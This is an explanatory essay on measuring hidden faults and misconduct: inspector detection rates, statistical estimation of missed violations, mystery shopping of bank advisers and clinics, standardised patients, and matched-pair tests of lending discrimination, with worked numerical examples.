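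Two separate reports on the same scene can also help estimate what both inspectors missed. In an invented example, Ana finds 12 faults in a kitchen and Ben finds 10, and 6 faults appear on both lists. Ben found 6 of Ana's 12, which suggests he finds about half of what is there, so the total would be about 20. The two lists contain 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unseen. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It works only if Ben is as likely to find a fault Ana missed as one she found. If both notice the obvious faults and overlook the obscure ones, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

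### Why the same inspector finds more on some visits

Inspectors' thoroughness also varies over the day. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors cited 3.15 percent fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. At that rate, the fourth restaurant of the day would get about 9 percent fewer citations than the first. Inspectors also cited about 5 percent fewer violations on visits that might make them finish later than usual.

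The researchers checked whether inspectors were leaving cleaner restaurants until last, and found that this did not explain the decline. They think inspectors get tired, because asking more questions, measuring temperatures in a walk-in freezer and writing up a violation all take effort. The effect is too small to explain the 21 percent gap between first and later inspections in Las Vegas.

An inspector's previous visit also affects how many violations they cite. For every extra violation inspectors cited at one business, they cited 1.51 percent more at the next. They also cited more if the last business had got worse since its own previous inspection. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad restaurant affects an inspector's mood and lowers their expectations of other restaurants.

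The published version of the paper, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, uses the time inspectors have already spent on inspections to measure the effect of the working day. It estimates that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if the effect of a bad previous visit were twice as strong and the effects of the working day disappeared. This treats the extra citations as real violations that would otherwise be missed. That is plausible when a tired inspector would have skipped the freezer. It is less certain when an inspector has just left a filthy kitchen, because they may cite borderline cases at the next restaurant that most of their colleagues would accept. The number of citations alone is not enough to distinguish missed violations from borderline cases.

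Inspectors may also miss faults because they forget to check for them, and a checklist is the obvious remedy. King County unintentionally tested one in 2005, when it revised its health code. Before the revision, inspectors had to recall all violations from memory. Afterwards, they had a checklist for the violations classed as critical but still had to recall the others. *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (2018), by Ho, Sherman and Wyman, examines the change, and the Cato Institute published their summary of the results.

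The researchers focused on 15 violations whose wording had not changed. They compared how citations changed for the violations that had moved to the checklist and for those that had not. If restaurants had become dirtier or managers had demanded stricter inspections, citations for both groups should have risen together. If the checklist was useful, citations should have risen more for the violations on it. The data covered 95,087 inspections between 2001 and 2009 by 37 inspectors who worked both before and after the change. The researchers also compared the same inspectors at the same establishments.

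The checklist had no appreciable effect, and the study was large enough to rule out even a moderate one, but giving a violation more prominence had a pronounced effect. A tick-box for each rule therefore seems to do little for inspectors who already know the rules. Peer review may have worked better because it made inspectors discuss what a violation looks like and when to cite it. Neither checklists nor peer review would help much with an inspector under pressure not to cite.

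### Separating faults from detection with statistics

Most inspection records come from one inspector on one visit. Detection controlled estimation is a statistical method that uses such records to estimate how much the inspectors missed. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed it in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), which used more than 1,000 inspections of nuclear reactors, and in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990).

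The method uses two equations, one for whether there is a fault and one for whether the inspector finds it. A clean report can come about in two ways, and the method adds up their probabilities:

Chance of a clean report = chance of no fault + (chance of a fault × chance that the inspector misses it)

A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the reports. This can work because some factors appear in only one of the equations. For example, the age of a restaurant's fridge affects whether there is a fault, while the inspector's experience affects whether they find it.

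Suppose two inspectors each visit 100 kitchens drawn at random from the same district. Ana reports 30 as unsafe and Ben reports 15. Since both samples should contain about the same number of unsafe kitchens, Ben's detection rate is about half of Ana's. If Ana finds every unsafe kitchen, 30 percent of kitchens are unsafe and Ben finds half of them. If she finds only 60 percent of the unsafe kitchens, half of all kitchens are unsafe and Ben finds 30 percent of them. The comparison between the two inspectors is fairly secure, but the estimate of how many kitchens are unsafe depends on how many we think the best inspector misses.

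In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991), Feinstein applied the method to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985. His first equation predicted how much income people had hidden, using details such as their income and whether they owned a business. His second predicted what fraction of it the examiner had found, using the examiner's grade, the complexity of the tax return and an individual score for each of the 43 examiners in each year who had at least 15 cases.

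Feinstein estimated that the average examiner found about half of the hidden income. By that estimate, total evasion was a little under twice what examiners had found, with a margin of error from about 1.6 to 2.4 times. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in what they found as differences between taxpayers did.

The tax authority, the IRS, had already estimated total evasion. Most of its estimates relied on a 1976 study in which examiners rechecked some audited returns with access to records that auditors did not normally have. For people who filed returns in 1982, the IRS put the tax lost at $46.2 billion and Feinstein put it at $47 billion. This agreement is good support for his overall estimate, because he used a statistical model rather than a second examination.

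Tax examiners generally believe that inflated deductions are easier to detect than hidden income, because deductions leave a paper trail. But when Feinstein modelled the two separately, the estimated detection rate was slightly lower for deductions, which he took as a reason for caution about the absolute rates. His estimated detection rate for the best examiners also ranged from about 75 percent to more than 90 percent depending on the model. He suggested giving a set of reference cases to some outstanding examiners, whose results would show more reliably how much there was to find.

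The model also assumed that examiners never reported evasion that had not happened. Feinstein wrote that people at the IRS believed this, but that it was worth investigating. The same assumption would be risky for restaurant inspections, given how often the King County inspectors disagreed.

Detection rates among nuclear inspectors seem to vary even more than the average tax figure suggests. In one study of 40 inspectors, cited by Ho, rates ranged from under 10 percent to over 60 percent. A reader who doesn't know which inspector wrote a report can therefore learn little about it from an average rate.

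### How much repeated visits add

A fault that lasts, such as a broken fridge, gives inspectors more than one chance to find it. If *s* is the detection rate on one visit and *n* is the number of visits, the chance that at least one visit finds the fault is:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

With a detection rate of 0.6, inspectors miss 40 percent of lasting faults on the first visit. They miss 40 percent of those on the second, which leaves 16 percent, and the third visit leaves 6.4 percent. Inspectors therefore find 93.6 percent in three visits. To find at least 95 percent, a regulator would need four visits at this rate and nine at a rate of 0.3.

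The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that visits miss faults independently of one another. In practice, some faults are obvious and others are hard to see, and inspectors with the same training may all overlook the same place. The table shows how much difference this makes. In each column, a single visit finds 60 percent of faults on average.

| Number of visits | Every fault has a 60% chance of detection | Half the faults have a 90% chance, half 30% | Two-thirds have a 90% chance, one-third have none |
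|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 82.8% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 91.6% | 66.7% |

In the last column, all the inspectors miss the same third of the faults, so even a hundred visits would not find them. A second visit finds most of the other faults that the first one missed, and further visits find almost nothing more.

Ho and Elias describe Ray Solis, a King County inspector with 18 years' experience who used to ask delicatessen managers to take their meat slicers apart. A year earlier, a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak at several venues. Ten inspectors could visit the same delicatessen and all report that it is clean if none of them opened the slicer. Three of Solis's colleagues said they had learned from him during the trial.

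If neither the state team nor the federal team looks at a certain part of a nursing home's work, the re-inspection will find no missed faults there, even if some exist. High agreement between inspectors may mean only that they have had the same training. To find faults that both teams miss, the second check has to use different evidence from the first, as the hospital bills did for falls in nursing homes and the additional income records did for tax returns.

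For faults that come and go, the formula must also include the chance that the fault is present during the visit. Suppose a restaurant leaves meat out of the fridge on one day in ten, and an inspector who is there that day has a 60 percent chance of noticing. One visit then has a 6 percent chance of finding the problem, and three visits at random have about a 17 percent chance. For rarer faults, the number of visits needed soon becomes impractical.

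Repeated visits produce more false alarms too. If a sound restaurant has a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing each visit, about 27 percent of sound restaurants will fail at least one visit in three. The regulator could instead act only when inspectors find the fault on at least two of three visits. With a detection rate of 60 percent per visit, the regulator would then catch about 65 percent of faulty restaurants and wrongly fail about 3 percent of sound ones. This is slightly better detection than a single visit provides, with far fewer false alarms, but it loses most of the extra detection that three visits could provide.

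### How misses and false alarms distort the results

Misses make a group of sites look better than it is, and false alarms make it look worse. If *p* is the share of sites that are really faulty, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share that inspectors report as faulty is:

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

In the earlier example of a city's restaurants, *p* was 5 percent, *s* was 70 percent and *f* was 10 percent, so inspectors would report 13 percent of restaurants as unsafe, more than twice the true share. If 40 percent were unsafe, the same inspectors would report only 34 percent. Missed faults and false alarms cancel out only when 25 percent of restaurants are unsafe. When faults are rare, false alarms usually distort the reported share more than missed faults do, because inspectors visit many more sound sites than faulty ones.

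Someone who knows both error rates can calculate the true share by subtracting the false alarm rate from the reported share and dividing the result by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. For the city, 0.13 minus 0.10 is 0.03, and dividing by 0.60 gives the correct 5 percent. If the city believed its false alarm rate was 8 percent when it was really 10, the same calculation would give about 8 percent, overestimating the share of unsafe restaurants by more than half.

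There is much less evidence about false alarms than about misses. GAO looked only for faults that states had missed or understated, and Feinstein's tax model left out false alarms. The King County disagreements must include some false alarms, but they don't show which inspector was wrong. Providers have a reason to challenge false alarms but not to report faults the inspector missed.

Both kinds of error also make good and bad areas look more alike. If 10 percent of restaurants are unsafe in one city and 20 percent in another, inspectors with the same error rates would report 16 and 22 percent. The second city's rate of unsafe restaurants is twice as high but would look only about 40 percent higher. If its inspectors were also more lenient, it might look no higher.

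King County's restaurant grades, introduced in 2017, are partly meant to correct for some inspectors being stricter than others. Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021), in *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, describe a system that counts only critical violations, which inspectors cite much more reliably than minor ones. It averages the results of up to four inspections and ranks each restaurant against others in the same inspector's area. They found that these grades predicted later inspection results better than conventional grades did and depended less on which inspector visited. However, ranking within an area can hide real differences between areas, so a restaurant might get a good grade because others nearby are worse.

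Better inspection can make standards appear to fall. In King County, citations by the inspectors in peer review rose by almost a fifth in a few months, which on its own might have suggested that restaurants had become worse. The department could tell that they had not, because it could compare those figures with citations by the other half of its staff, who were still inspecting in the old way.

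## How mystery shopping works in shops, banks and clinics

An inspector can openly check a restaurant's fridge, but a bank adviser who knew they were talking to an inspector would be on their best behaviour. To find out what the adviser usually tells a customer with £30,000 to invest, somebody has to pose as one.

In 2012 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, arranged 231 such visits to six major firms in retail banking. Its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, hosts the results online as *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013). The regulator judged the advice unsuitable for the customer on 11 percent of the visits. On another 15 percent, the adviser had asked too few questions for the regulator to tell whether the advice was suitable. The review describes a covert visit from planning to scoring, and medical researchers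 who use the same method have documented some steps in more detail.

### Choosing the question and the customer

A covert visit needs a question that can be answered from a conversation and a standard for judging the answer. The British regulator asked whether the advice suited the customer and whether the adviser gave the information its rules required. If it had asked shoppers whether the bank was good, each shopper would have had to make up their own standard.

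Researchers who tested telephone advice at Dutch out-of-hours medical centres settled the right answers before anyone made a call. They wrote seven cases, which a panel of general practitioners checked for realism. According to *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, the doctors agreed that self-care advice was reasonable in four cases and that a doctor should see the patient the same evening in the other three. A nurse who politely told one of those three callers to wait until morning had still made a mistake.

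The next decision is what kind of customer to send. A market research firm recruited the bank shoppers from volunteers on its panel. It excluded people with more than £150,000, because banks might refer them to a service for the wealthy, and people with more than £15,000 of unsecured debt, because good advice might be to pay it off. Shoppers said they wanted to invest £30,000 to £40,000 for growth, and answered every other question truthfully about their own lives. An adviser is unlikely to detect a shopper who is telling the truth, but each shopper has different needs, so the regulator had to work out what would have been suitable for each one. The Dutch callers worked from a scenario that gave them personal details, a medical complaint, a mood and answers to likely questions. This makes calls easier to compare, but a caller may not know how to answer if the nurse asks something unexpected.

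The result can depend largely on the mix of customers. On 90 percent of the bank visits, the shopper wanted to invest for at least five years. On the other 10 percent, or about 23 visits, the shopper needed the money back in three or four years, and most of these visits ended in unsuitable advice. They therefore accounted for at least 12 of the roughly 25 unsuitable recommendations. If half the shoppers had needed their money back that soon, the same advisers would have given unsuitable advice on about 30 percent of visits instead of 11 percent. The regulator spread the visits over many branches and advisers and was confident that the results were representative of each firm's wider sales, but it chose the mix of customers itself.

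### Recruiting and training testers

Two testers with the same instructions can get different treatment because one is cheerful and the other is curt. Suppose Maria visits all the northern branches of a bank and Tom visits all the southern ones. If the northern branches score higher, the bank cannot tell whether their staff give better service or are just nicer to Maria. It can avoid this problem by assigning visits at random or by sending both testers to both regions. A tester's sex or race may also change how staff treat them, and matched-pair tests are designed to measure that difference.

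Training reduces these differences. In *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, researchers in Pakistan recruited 32 members of the public, trained them for two months, then chose 23 and assigned cases according to how well each had done in rehearsals. They avoided professional actors because they wanted ordinary people. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, researchers in China trained 10 people for a week to consult doctors online. They excluded medical students, whose knowledge might have influenced the doctors.

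The bank review, by contrast, limited each shopper to one visit per firm and two in total. At least 116 people must therefore have taken part, and no one person's manner could affect the results much. The shoppers did not know that the regulator had commissioned the visits, so they could not try to please it.

Readers of many published studies cannot judge whether the testers were alike. *Using the Simulated Patient Method to Evaluate the Community Pharmacy Management* reviews eight studies of how pharmacies deal with childhood diarrhoea. None clearly explained what the researchers had done to reduce differences between testers, and two did not give the number of testers.

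### The visit and the record

Testers should be served by whoever would serve an ordinary customer. In *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers*, a study of Chinese cities, testers could not choose their doctor and saw the next one available to a patient like them. The Dutch callers rang on different days of the week to reach different nurses. The bank shoppers went through as much of the investment process as they could without completing an investment.

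If staff recognise a tester, the visit is no better than an open inspection, and may be worse because the organisers don't know it has gone wrong. None of the Chinese telemedicine doctors voiced suspicion, so the researchers recorded a detection rate of zero. But a doctor who suspected something had little reason to say so, and a patient on a phone screen gives fewer clues than one in the room. Asking doctors afterwards which patients they thought were fake would be a better check.

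Relying on shoppers' memory is also a weakness. A shopper who fills in a form the evening after a visit may remember that the adviser was friendly but forget whether she mentioned charges. The bank shoppers recorded all their meetings and handed over the recordings with any documents they had received. In the study of Chinese cities, testers wore hidden recorders, and trained investigators took them through a questionnaire as soon as they left. The telemedicine testers only had to save screenshots.

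Shoppers also know beforehand what they will have to report, whereas real customers usually answer a survey afterwards, as Ipsos' *Demystifying Mystery Shopping* (2025) points out. Ipsos sells both mystery shopping and customer surveys. Knowing the questions helps shoppers notice whether the assistant offered a receipt, but it can also make them notice things that other customers would ignore.

A scoring sheet works best when its questions are about events. A recording can confirm the answer to "Did the adviser ask about your debts?", but the answer to "Did the adviser seem interested in you?" depends on the shopper, who may be generous to an adviser they liked. The British regulator avoided this problem by having shoppers collect the evidence and then assessing the recordings and documents itself.

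For quality control, a second person can score the same recording without seeing the first score. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, a 2019 study that compared doctors' notes with what they did, agreement between independent raters ranged from 92 to 98 percent. High agreement means that the scoring is consistent, but someone still has to listen to check that the tester kept to the scenario, because two raters can agree about a visit in which the tester gave the wrong symptoms.

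### What shoppers' scores predict in retail

Companies worldwide spent about $2 billion on mystery shopping agencies in 2016, according to figures cited in *Mystery Shopping as a Strategic Management Practice in Multi-Site Firms* (Block, Friebel and colleagues, 2022). The three chains in the study paid about €25 to €50 a visit, which suggests 40 to 80 million visits a year worldwide. A head office that pays for these visits presumably expects high-scoring shops to have happier customers or higher sales.

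In *Do mystery shoppers really predict customer satisfaction and sales performance?*, Blessing (2019) found that this expectation did not hold at three service retail chains. Shoppers' scores had no substantial correlation with customer satisfaction or sales, whereas the satisfaction reported by real customers did correlate with sales. Blessing concluded that mystery shoppers are poor stand-ins for real customers. Block and colleagues also found little correlation between shoppers' scores and sales.

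Some of this could be due to noise. The reliability of a shop's average score is the share of the variation between shops that reflects real differences:

Reliability = *B* / (*B* + *W* / *n*)

Here *B* is the variance between shops' true scores, *W* is the variance between visits to the same shop, and *n* is the number of visits. Suppose shops' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, while scores for one shop vary between visits with a standard deviation of 9, because the staff, the hour and the shopper change. One visit then has a reliability of 9 / (9 + 81), or 10 percent. Twelve visits raise it to 57 percent. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.5 with sales would appear as about 0.16 after one visit and 0.38 after twelve.

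Earlier research by the marketing scholar Adam Finn, cited by Block and colleagues, found that mystery shoppers' measurements were more reliable than those from customer surveys, probably because mystery shoppers are trained and look for specific actions. This is compatible with Blessing's result. One mystery shopper may give a more reliable account than one customer, but a shop may get only a few mystery shopping visits in a year and hundreds of survey answers.

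A second possibility is that shoppers accurately measure things that customers don't care about. Gallup asked 500 customers of a large retailer a mystery shopper's questions and found no statistically valid relationship between their answers and their attachment to the brand or plans to stay loyal. This test avoids the problem of too few visits, since real customers supplied the answers. Gallup sells customer surveys, so it has an interest in the result. It does accept that shoppers are useful for narrower tasks, such as timing queues at a bank.

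Block and colleagues argue that the purpose of mystery shopping is to reward service that helps the whole chain, not to predict a shop's own sales. In their model, each shop divides its time between selling and service, such as cleaning and helping customers. Bad service in one shop puts people off the whole chain, but the manager's bonus depends only on that shop's sales. Suppose one shop in a chain of 100 equal shops spends an extra hour cleaning. It loses 1 percent of its sales because nobody is selling, but the chain's better reputation raises sales in every shop by 0.05 percent. The shop loses 0.95 percent overall, so its manager won't do it. The chain loses 0.01 percent of its total sales and gains 0.05 percent, so head office wants the cleaning done and can use mystery shopping to reward the manager for it.

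The model predicts that a chain will try to hold all its shops to a similar standard. Scores in the three chains did vary little, but they would also vary little if shoppers gave nearly everyone good marks. The chains could check whether shoppers were too lenient by having someone else score recordings of a sample of visits. Supervisors whose shops scored well were also much more likely to receive bonuses, which is not very surprising because all three chains paid bonuses partly for service.

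### Teenagers buying video games

Reliability is a much smaller problem when the result is either a sale or a refusal. The US Federal Trade Commission has repeatedly sent 13- to 16-year-olds, without a parent, to buy films, music and games that the industry's ratings reserve for older customers. In 2003 the FTC tested 899 cinemas and shops in 39 states. The table shows how often the testers could buy a video game rated M, for ages 17 and over.

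| Survey | Share of testers who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 84% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2013 | 13% |

In the first survey, in 2000, shops turned away 16 percent of testers, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. The trade association for entertainment retailers credited the later improvement to the industry's spending on enforcement. The surveys can't confirm that by themselves, because there was no comparable group of shops that the FTC left alone. Other retailers did less well over the same period. In 2013 the FTC found that music shops had for the first time turned away more than half of the testers, and that 24 percent of testers could still buy a ticket to an R-rated film.

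The figures could also change if testers visited a different mix of shops. In 2006 the FTC reported that testers could buy games on 35 percent of attempts at national chains and 63 percent at regional or local shops. Together with the overall 42 percent, this implies that about three-quarters of the attempts were at national chains. If the share had been nine-tenths, the overall result would have been about 38 percent, even if every shop had behaved the same. The testers' ages and appearance also matter, since a tall 16-year-old will find it easier to buy a game than a 13-year-old. Neither effect is likely to account for a fall from 84 percent to 13 percent, so shops almost certainly did become stricter. The surveys don't measure how many teenagers get the games another way, such as by asking an older brother.

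### What advisers said and what they wrote down

The British bank visits also let the regulator compare a conversation with the provider's record of it. After a meeting, the adviser gives the customer a suitability report, which sets out the customer's aims and explains the recommendation. On 17 percent of visits, the report was misleading or left out the disadvantages of the advice. Most of the misleading statements were in reports that did not match what was said in the meeting.

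One shopper told her adviser she wanted to invest for three years and then spend the money on a holiday. The adviser recommended a medium- to long-term product and wrote in the report that she wanted to invest for "at least five years". Another adviser entered a 20-year term into the firm's system so it would allow a riskier investment, and told the customer he could take the money out after three years.

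Bank staff check samples of these files for bad advice. Anyone reading the first file would have found a long-term product and a customer who apparently wanted one. The adviser who gave the bad advice had also written the record of it, much as nursing homes filled in the forms about their own residents' falls. The regulator worried that firms' own checkers would therefore miss poor advice, and that complaints staff might wrongly reject a customer's complaint.

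The review is weaker as a comparison between firms. It found that the level of poor advice varied significantly among the six, but each firm received only about 38 visits. With a sample that small, a firm that gave poor advice to 26 percent of customers could easily have shown a rate anywhere from 12 to 40 percent. The regulator did not name the firms, though the Financial Services Consumer Panel (2013) thought it should have and asked for tougher penalties. The firms agreed to retrain advisers and look for past customers who had received bad advice, and the regulator opened an enforcement investigation into one firm.

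The recordings could not show why advisers recommended unsuitable products. Some advisers had collected all the information they needed and still gave bad advice, which made the regulator suspect sales targets and bonuses. An American study, *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), examined this question more directly by sending advisers trained testers with different existing investments. Some testers held a portfolio that chased recent high returns, a mistake that benefits advisers because it generates business. Others held low-fee index funds, which follow the whole market and earn advisers little.

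Advisers tended to encourage clients who chased returns, and to push actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. If they were only trying to correct mistakes, they would have discouraged chasing returns and left the low-fee portfolios alone. Schoar testified to Congress that many advisers earn their income from the fees their customers generate, and that honest advisers may struggle to compete when customers know little about finance. The results fit that explanation well, but they don't prove that advisers were cynical, since someone paid to sell active funds may sincerely come to believe in them.

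According to Bhattacharya, who later tested financial advice in Hong Kong, the American advisers discouraged women from buying actively managed or international funds. Mullainathan and colleagues had not designed their study to measure this, which illustrates how a tester's sex can affect results even when researchers aren't studying it.

### Patients who are not ill

Medical researchers call their testers standardised patients, healthy people who have each learned to present one illness in the same way every time. Because the researchers chose the illness, they know the correct diagnosis, which they rarely know for certain with a real patient. They can also send the same case to many doctors, so a clinic does not look worse just because its patients are sicker.

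*The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* (2022) used standardised patients with symptoms of diabetes in 97 visits to village clinics and township health centres in rural China. A know-do gap is the difference between what clinicians know and what they do with a patient. On average, the clinicians carried out 5 of the 29 recommended questions and examinations, and fewer than 3 of the 9 essential ones. Of the 92 who gave a diagnosis, 80 percent correctly identified diabetes, but only 34 percent of the 94 who offered treatment chose the correct one. A written examination could have missed this, because a clinician may know which questions to ask and still not ask them.

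Medical records are a cheaper source of information about what clinicians do. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 systematic review, includes a study that compared records with the accounts of standardised patients. The records included 70 percent of the necessary actions that clinicians had taken and 65 percent of the unnecessary ones. They also included 36 percent of the necessary actions that, according to the patients, clinicians had not taken, and 19 percent of the unnecessary ones. The patients may have forgotten some of these actions, which is one reason to use hidden recorders.

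Records can also make doctors look worse. In another study in the review, researchers compared records with audio recordings of routine consultations. The records included only 31 percent of the advice on stopping smoking and 29 percent of the counselling about alcohol that doctors had given, and they almost never listed advice that doctors had not given. An inspector who relied on those files would have thought the doctors were neglecting these subjects. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared notes with recordings of 49 visits by American veterans. The notes accurately reflected the discussion of problems raised by the patient in 31 visits, and of problems raised by the clinician in only 21. The study covered just 11 clinicians, all of whom had agreed to take part, so it doesn't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

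Standardised patients are limited to illnesses that a healthy person can imitate. They can describe chest pain, for example, but can't produce an abnormal heart trace. They are also always new to the doctor, which makes them a poor test of how well a clinic looks after its long-term patients.

### What a covert customer can and cannot see

A covert customer can find out what staff advise, how they behave, whether they refuse a request, and how long people wait. Price is also easy to check if the tester pays. In the study of Chinese cities, testers bought all the medicines that doctors prescribed and paid every fee, so the researchers knew what a patient would have spent.

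The tester can also follow a problem from one department to the next. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) describes how the British charity Money and Mental Health tested a bank's in-app chat with a shopper who disclosed a mental health problem. A chatbot passed the shopper to a member of staff within about a minute. The shopper then said they were uncomfortable using the telephone, and the adviser transferred the chat to a specialist team instead of asking them to call. The bank's figures on response times would not show whether the customer had to explain everything twice. The charity, which works with the bank, chose this one good visit as an example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

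The same shopper could not have checked whether the bank stored the disclosure securely. Customers do not see kitchens, staff files or medicine cupboards, and they see one case at a time, so they would not notice that a clinic treats patients differently on Fridays. They also leave before most of the harm occurs. The bank shoppers never invested, so nobody could see whether they would have lost money. The regulator had to judge suitability from the risks at the time. This is arguably fairer to the adviser, since a reckless investment sometimes pays off.

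Covert visits and open inspections can fill some of each other's gaps. For example, a shopper could secretly record a meeting at a bank, and an inspector could then use their authority to obtain the bank's file on that meeting and compare the two. The recording would provide a true account that the bank could not edit.

### Deceiving staff and using their time

Asking staff to consent to a particular covert visit would ruin it, so the usual compromise is a general warning like the one the MRS requires. This gives staff some chance to object without letting them spot the tester. The MRS ban on recording staff whom a regulator has not warned is a more serious obstacle, because recordings are what made the bank visits so informative.

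One argument for deception is that testers see only what any customer would see, in a conversation that the employee is paid to have. Another is that a bad adviser's customers may lose their savings, which they never agreed to either. But testers take up other people's time. If each bank visit took two hours, the 231 visits took 462 hours of advisers' time, and an adviser paid by commission earned nothing from them. The harm is more serious in medicine. A Dutch caller with an invented illness could keep a real patient waiting on the line, which is a good reason to keep calls short and make only as many as the question requires.

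Testers also need protection. A healthy person who describes symptoms convincingly may be offered an injection, so the researchers in Pakistan taught their testers how to avoid invasive tests, injections and medicines.

Researchers can tell people about the deception afterwards and let them withdraw, but withdrawals can damage the results. The 2019 study that compared doctors' notes with their behaviour began with 12 doctors, who had all agreed to take part without knowing everything about it. When the researchers revealed the deception, 3 doctors withdrew over privacy concerns, which removed 60 of the 240 observed consultations. If the doctors with the least accurate notes were the most likely to leave, the remaining 180 consultations would make the notes look more accurate than they were. The researchers can't check this without using the withdrawn data, which would break their promise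 to the doctors who left.

The consequences for individual employees depend on how the organisation uses the scores. The British regulator used its visits to judge firms, so one adviser's poor visit had little effect on the total. The retail chains also used service scores in deciding bonuses. At the 10 percent reliability in the earlier example, a bonus based on one visit would depend far more on luck than on the employee's service.

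## How matched-pair tests detect discrimination

A mystery shopper can report that a bank refused to discuss a loan, but not whether it would have refused somebody of another race. In 2023, two men, one Black and one white, met the same banker at the same branch as testers for *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024), a study by the US Department of Justice and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. The banker told the Black tester that his business was too small for any of the bank's small business loans, but encouraged the white tester, whose business was the same size, to apply for a line of credit worth 10 percent of his revenue. Without the white tester's visit, the refusal would have looked like ordinary policy.

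In a *matched-pair test*, two testers who are alike in every relevant way except one trait make the same request at the same business, and researchers compare how staff treat them. A single pair can mislead, because staff may have been busier on one of the two days. Researchers therefore send many pairs and try to prevent other differences from consistently favouring one group.

### Making the comparison fair

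The testers in each CFPB pair were of the same sex and claimed to own similar businesses, with fewer than ten employees and yearly revenue of $100,000 to $400,000. Their credit scores were high, typically over 700. Staff might have become suspicious if two customers had told the same story, so the researchers varied the details a little and gave the Black tester slightly stronger finances. If those small differences affected the bankers, they should have helped the Black testers. Worse treatment of Black testers is therefore stronger evidence of discrimination, but equal treatment would not quite prove that the bank was fair.

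The order of the visits matters when what the testers ask for can run out. In a housing test by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), an agent showed a white tester two apartments. Two hours later, the agent's office told a Hispanic tester that nothing was available. The agent may have discriminated, but somebody could also have rented the apartments in between. If researchers toss a coin to decide who goes first, such chance events should affect both groups about equally over many pairs, although researchers still can't tell whether one explains the result in any single pair.

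Testers should also not know how their partners were treated. A tester who hears that the banker offered her partner coffee may judge her own visit more harshly. Ross (2002), in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, describes the usual procedure, in which each tester reports alone and an independent person later compares the reports. Testers can still guess what the study is about. A Black tester who expects discrimination may rate an awkward conversation lower than a white tester would, which is another reason to ask testers about events instead of impressions.

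Researchers also need to decide in advance which differences count. The CFPB testers answered more than 70 questions after each visit. If researchers test 70 unrelated questions and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, they can expect three or four apparent differences even if staff treat everyone alike. Choosing the most striking ones afterwards could make a fair bank look biased. The CFPB planned its outcome measures before looking at the data and combined most of the questions into a few scores.

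The CFPB's report describes in detail how testers were matched and trained, but not whether the order of visits was random or whether testers knew their partners' results. The visits in a pair were several days apart, and a bank does not run out of loans as a landlord runs out of apartments, so the order probably matters less than in housing. Knowing about a partner's visit could have had a more serious effect on testers' ratings.

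### The CFPB's study of small business lending

The researchers sent 50 pairs of testers to 50 branches of 23 banks, with half of the branches in Nassau County, New York, and half in Fairfax County, Virginia. They chose the branches at random from banks with at least $10 billion in assets. Each tester asked about a loan or line of credit of less than $100,000 to expand a business, and secretly recorded the conversation, which both states allow if one participant consents. The visits lasted 32 minutes on average. In four of the 100 visits, the tester could not meet anybody to discuss credit.

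The table shows the study's ten main measures. The *p-value* is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if race made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | White testers | Black testers | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging and discouraging actions by staff (0 to 16, higher is better) | 9.56 | 8.80 | 0.03 |
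| How encouraged the tester felt (1 to 7) | 5.79 | 5.19 | 0.04 |
| Staff discussed a product the tester had asked for | 98% | 94% | 0.16 |
| Staff discussed a product the tester had not asked for | 39% | 59% | 0.02 |
| Polite actions, such as a greeting (0 to 6) | 4.30 | 4.32 | 0.47 |
| Rating of customer service (2 to 8) | 6.79 | 6.31 | 0.08 |
| Rating of the banker (1 to 7) | 6.17 | 5.66 | 0.03 |
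| Items of information staff requested (0 to 16) | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.43 |
| How much business information they discussed (1 to 4) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 0.23 |
| The bank got in touch after the visit | 27% | 33% | 0.19 |

The clearest difference was in the products bankers brought up without being asked. These included business credit cards, which usually charge more interest than a business loan, and loans secured on the owner's home, which the owner could lose if the business failed. Bankers mentioned loans secured on property to five Black testers and one white tester. In one pair, the banker steered the Black tester towards a home equity loan and recommended a business line of credit to the white tester.

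On six of the ten measures, the gap was not statistically significant. Staff were about equally likely to greet both groups, discuss the credit they had asked for and contact them afterwards. They also asked both groups for about the same amount of information, although the researchers had expected them to ask Black testers for more, as an earlier study of 26 pairs had found. On average, testers of both races felt encouraged to apply, so the study found a difference in how warmly banks treated good customers, not a general refusal to deal with Black customers.

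One question in the encouragement score was whether staff had said they were interested in an application. Staff said this to 19 of 48 white testers (40 percent) and 11 of 47 Black testers (23 percent), a difference of eight people. The p-values printed for the separate questions look like a misprint, since many of them repeat the white testers' average. A rough calculation that treats the testers as two separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.09 for this question, so the difference is suggestive but could fairly easily be chance.

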